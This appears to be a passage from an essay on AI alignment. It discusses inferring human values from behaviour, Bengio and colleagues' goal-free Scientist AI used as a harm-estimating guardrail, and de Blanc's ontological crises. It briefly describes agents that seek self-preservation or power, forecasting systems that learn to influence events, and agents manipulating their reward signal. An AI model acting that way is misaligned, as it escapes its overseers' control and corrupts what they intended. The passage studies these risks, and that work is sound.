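Since $\beta$ is positive, Lonnie is more likely to choose better actions, which rules out the possibility that he reliably works against his own goal. But this treats all his mistakes as random. If Lonnie drinks milk every time he falls ill abroad, an AI that makes this assumption will conclude that he values milk more than recovery.

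Another possible assumption is that a choice was a mistake if the person changes it after learning a relevant fact and is glad of the change. This assumption picks out the first row, and Railton and Yudkowsky both seem to rely on something like it. The test with stolen phones also needed an assumption of this kind, that the assistant chooses whatever it expects to have the higher utility.

Looking inside the agent may also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to stay in against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who could read the steps of her reasoning could tell which, but only by correctly identifying what each step referred to, a difficulty that truth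 probes also face.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of the necessary assumptions. With a few of these built in, an AI might be able to learn the rest from data.

### A system with knowledge and no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose an AI with no goals, called Scientist AI. It would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. This is close to a division between belief content and reasoning ability.

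The system's knowledge and computing power could grow while its training objective stayed the same. Training would reward good explanations of the data, never effects on the world. Bengio and colleagues want this because nobody knows how to set an AI agent's goals so that it reliably avoids unwanted behaviour. They argue that even an agent with a harmless-looking goal may try to preserve itself or gain power, since both would help it achieve that goal.

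They expect a Scientist AI to help with scientific research, including research on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a limit set by people.

Goals might emerge anyway. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election could discourage the candidate's supporters and so contribute to the loss. If training rewarded forecasts for coming true, the system could learn to influence events. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep the training objective independent of the system's effects on the world. Users could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence.

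Bengio and colleagues also argue that the training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power would bring the system closer to it. That would make a hidden agenda less likely, but a real network would only approximate the solution, and its remaining errors might be harmful. The paper is a research plan, so it cannot show how large those errors would be. Base models also are not given explicit goals in training, but they learn to imitate characters who have goals. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by training the system to explain what people do and write rather than imitate it.

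A guardrail still depends on values, because people have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. Their definition of harm also has to be translatable into whatever concepts the world model develops.

### When new knowledge replaces old concepts

Suppose a hospital's guardrail blocks any action likely to kill a patient, and its designers defined death as the permanent stopping of the heart. A ventilator can keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain has permanently stopped working. Switching off the ventilator would kill this patient under the designers' definition, but they may have chosen that definition only because they had never heard of such a case.

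de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the general problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and its goals may refer to things in that model. If it adopts a better model, the goals may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as a certain movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

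One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the signal only stands in for what the designers care about, and the agent might learn to manipulate it. His own approach is to translate each new state $s$ into old states $s'$ and give it the utility those old states had:

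$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

Here $\phi(s' \mid s)$ is the weight that the translation gives to old state $s'$.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thinks the agent should most plausibly still go to the right end, but mentions that it might instead stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected. Two translations produce these two answers:

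| New place | Old place, matched by what the agent sees and can do | Utility | Old place, matched by steps from the left end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 (one step from the goal) | 0 |

The agent prefers place 5 to place 4 under the first translation and the reverse under the second, although its original utilities and its knowledge of the corridor are the same in both cases.

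De Blanc chooses a translation by how well each model can predict what the other predicts. This favours the first translation, because the second treats new place 4 as the old right end and so wrongly predicts that the agent will see the end of the corridor there. De Blanc's program ran the search ten times from random starting points, and the best result was the translation in the second column.

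But a translation that predicts well may not preserve what the designers wanted. Perhaps they sent the agent to the right end because they knew of a charging socket three steps from the left end. The second translation would then be correct, even though it predicts the agent's observations badly. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models.

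### What each proposal has to assume

Coherent extrapolated volition needs some way to tell people's goals from their mistakes, which behaviour alone cannot provide. All three proposals also depend on the following premises, although each needs them in a different form:

| Premise | Full-information theories | Coherent extrapolated volition | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge can change without harming reasoning | The adviser can take in all the relevant facts and still reason well | The AI can keep learning, and can predict people who know far more, without either reasoning worse | The world model can grow while the inference machine still gives accurate probabilities |
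| Knowledge can change without moving values | The adviser's desires change only because the facts bear on them, and not as a side effect of learning | The AI keeps its aim as it learns, and people's predicted values change only in ways they would endorse | Learning about the world, including about agents, doesn't give the system goals |
| Values still apply to the new concepts | What the person cares about still makes sense in the adviser's picture of the world | Both people's wishes and the AI's aim of following them keep a clear meaning | People's definition of harm still picks out the right events in the world model |
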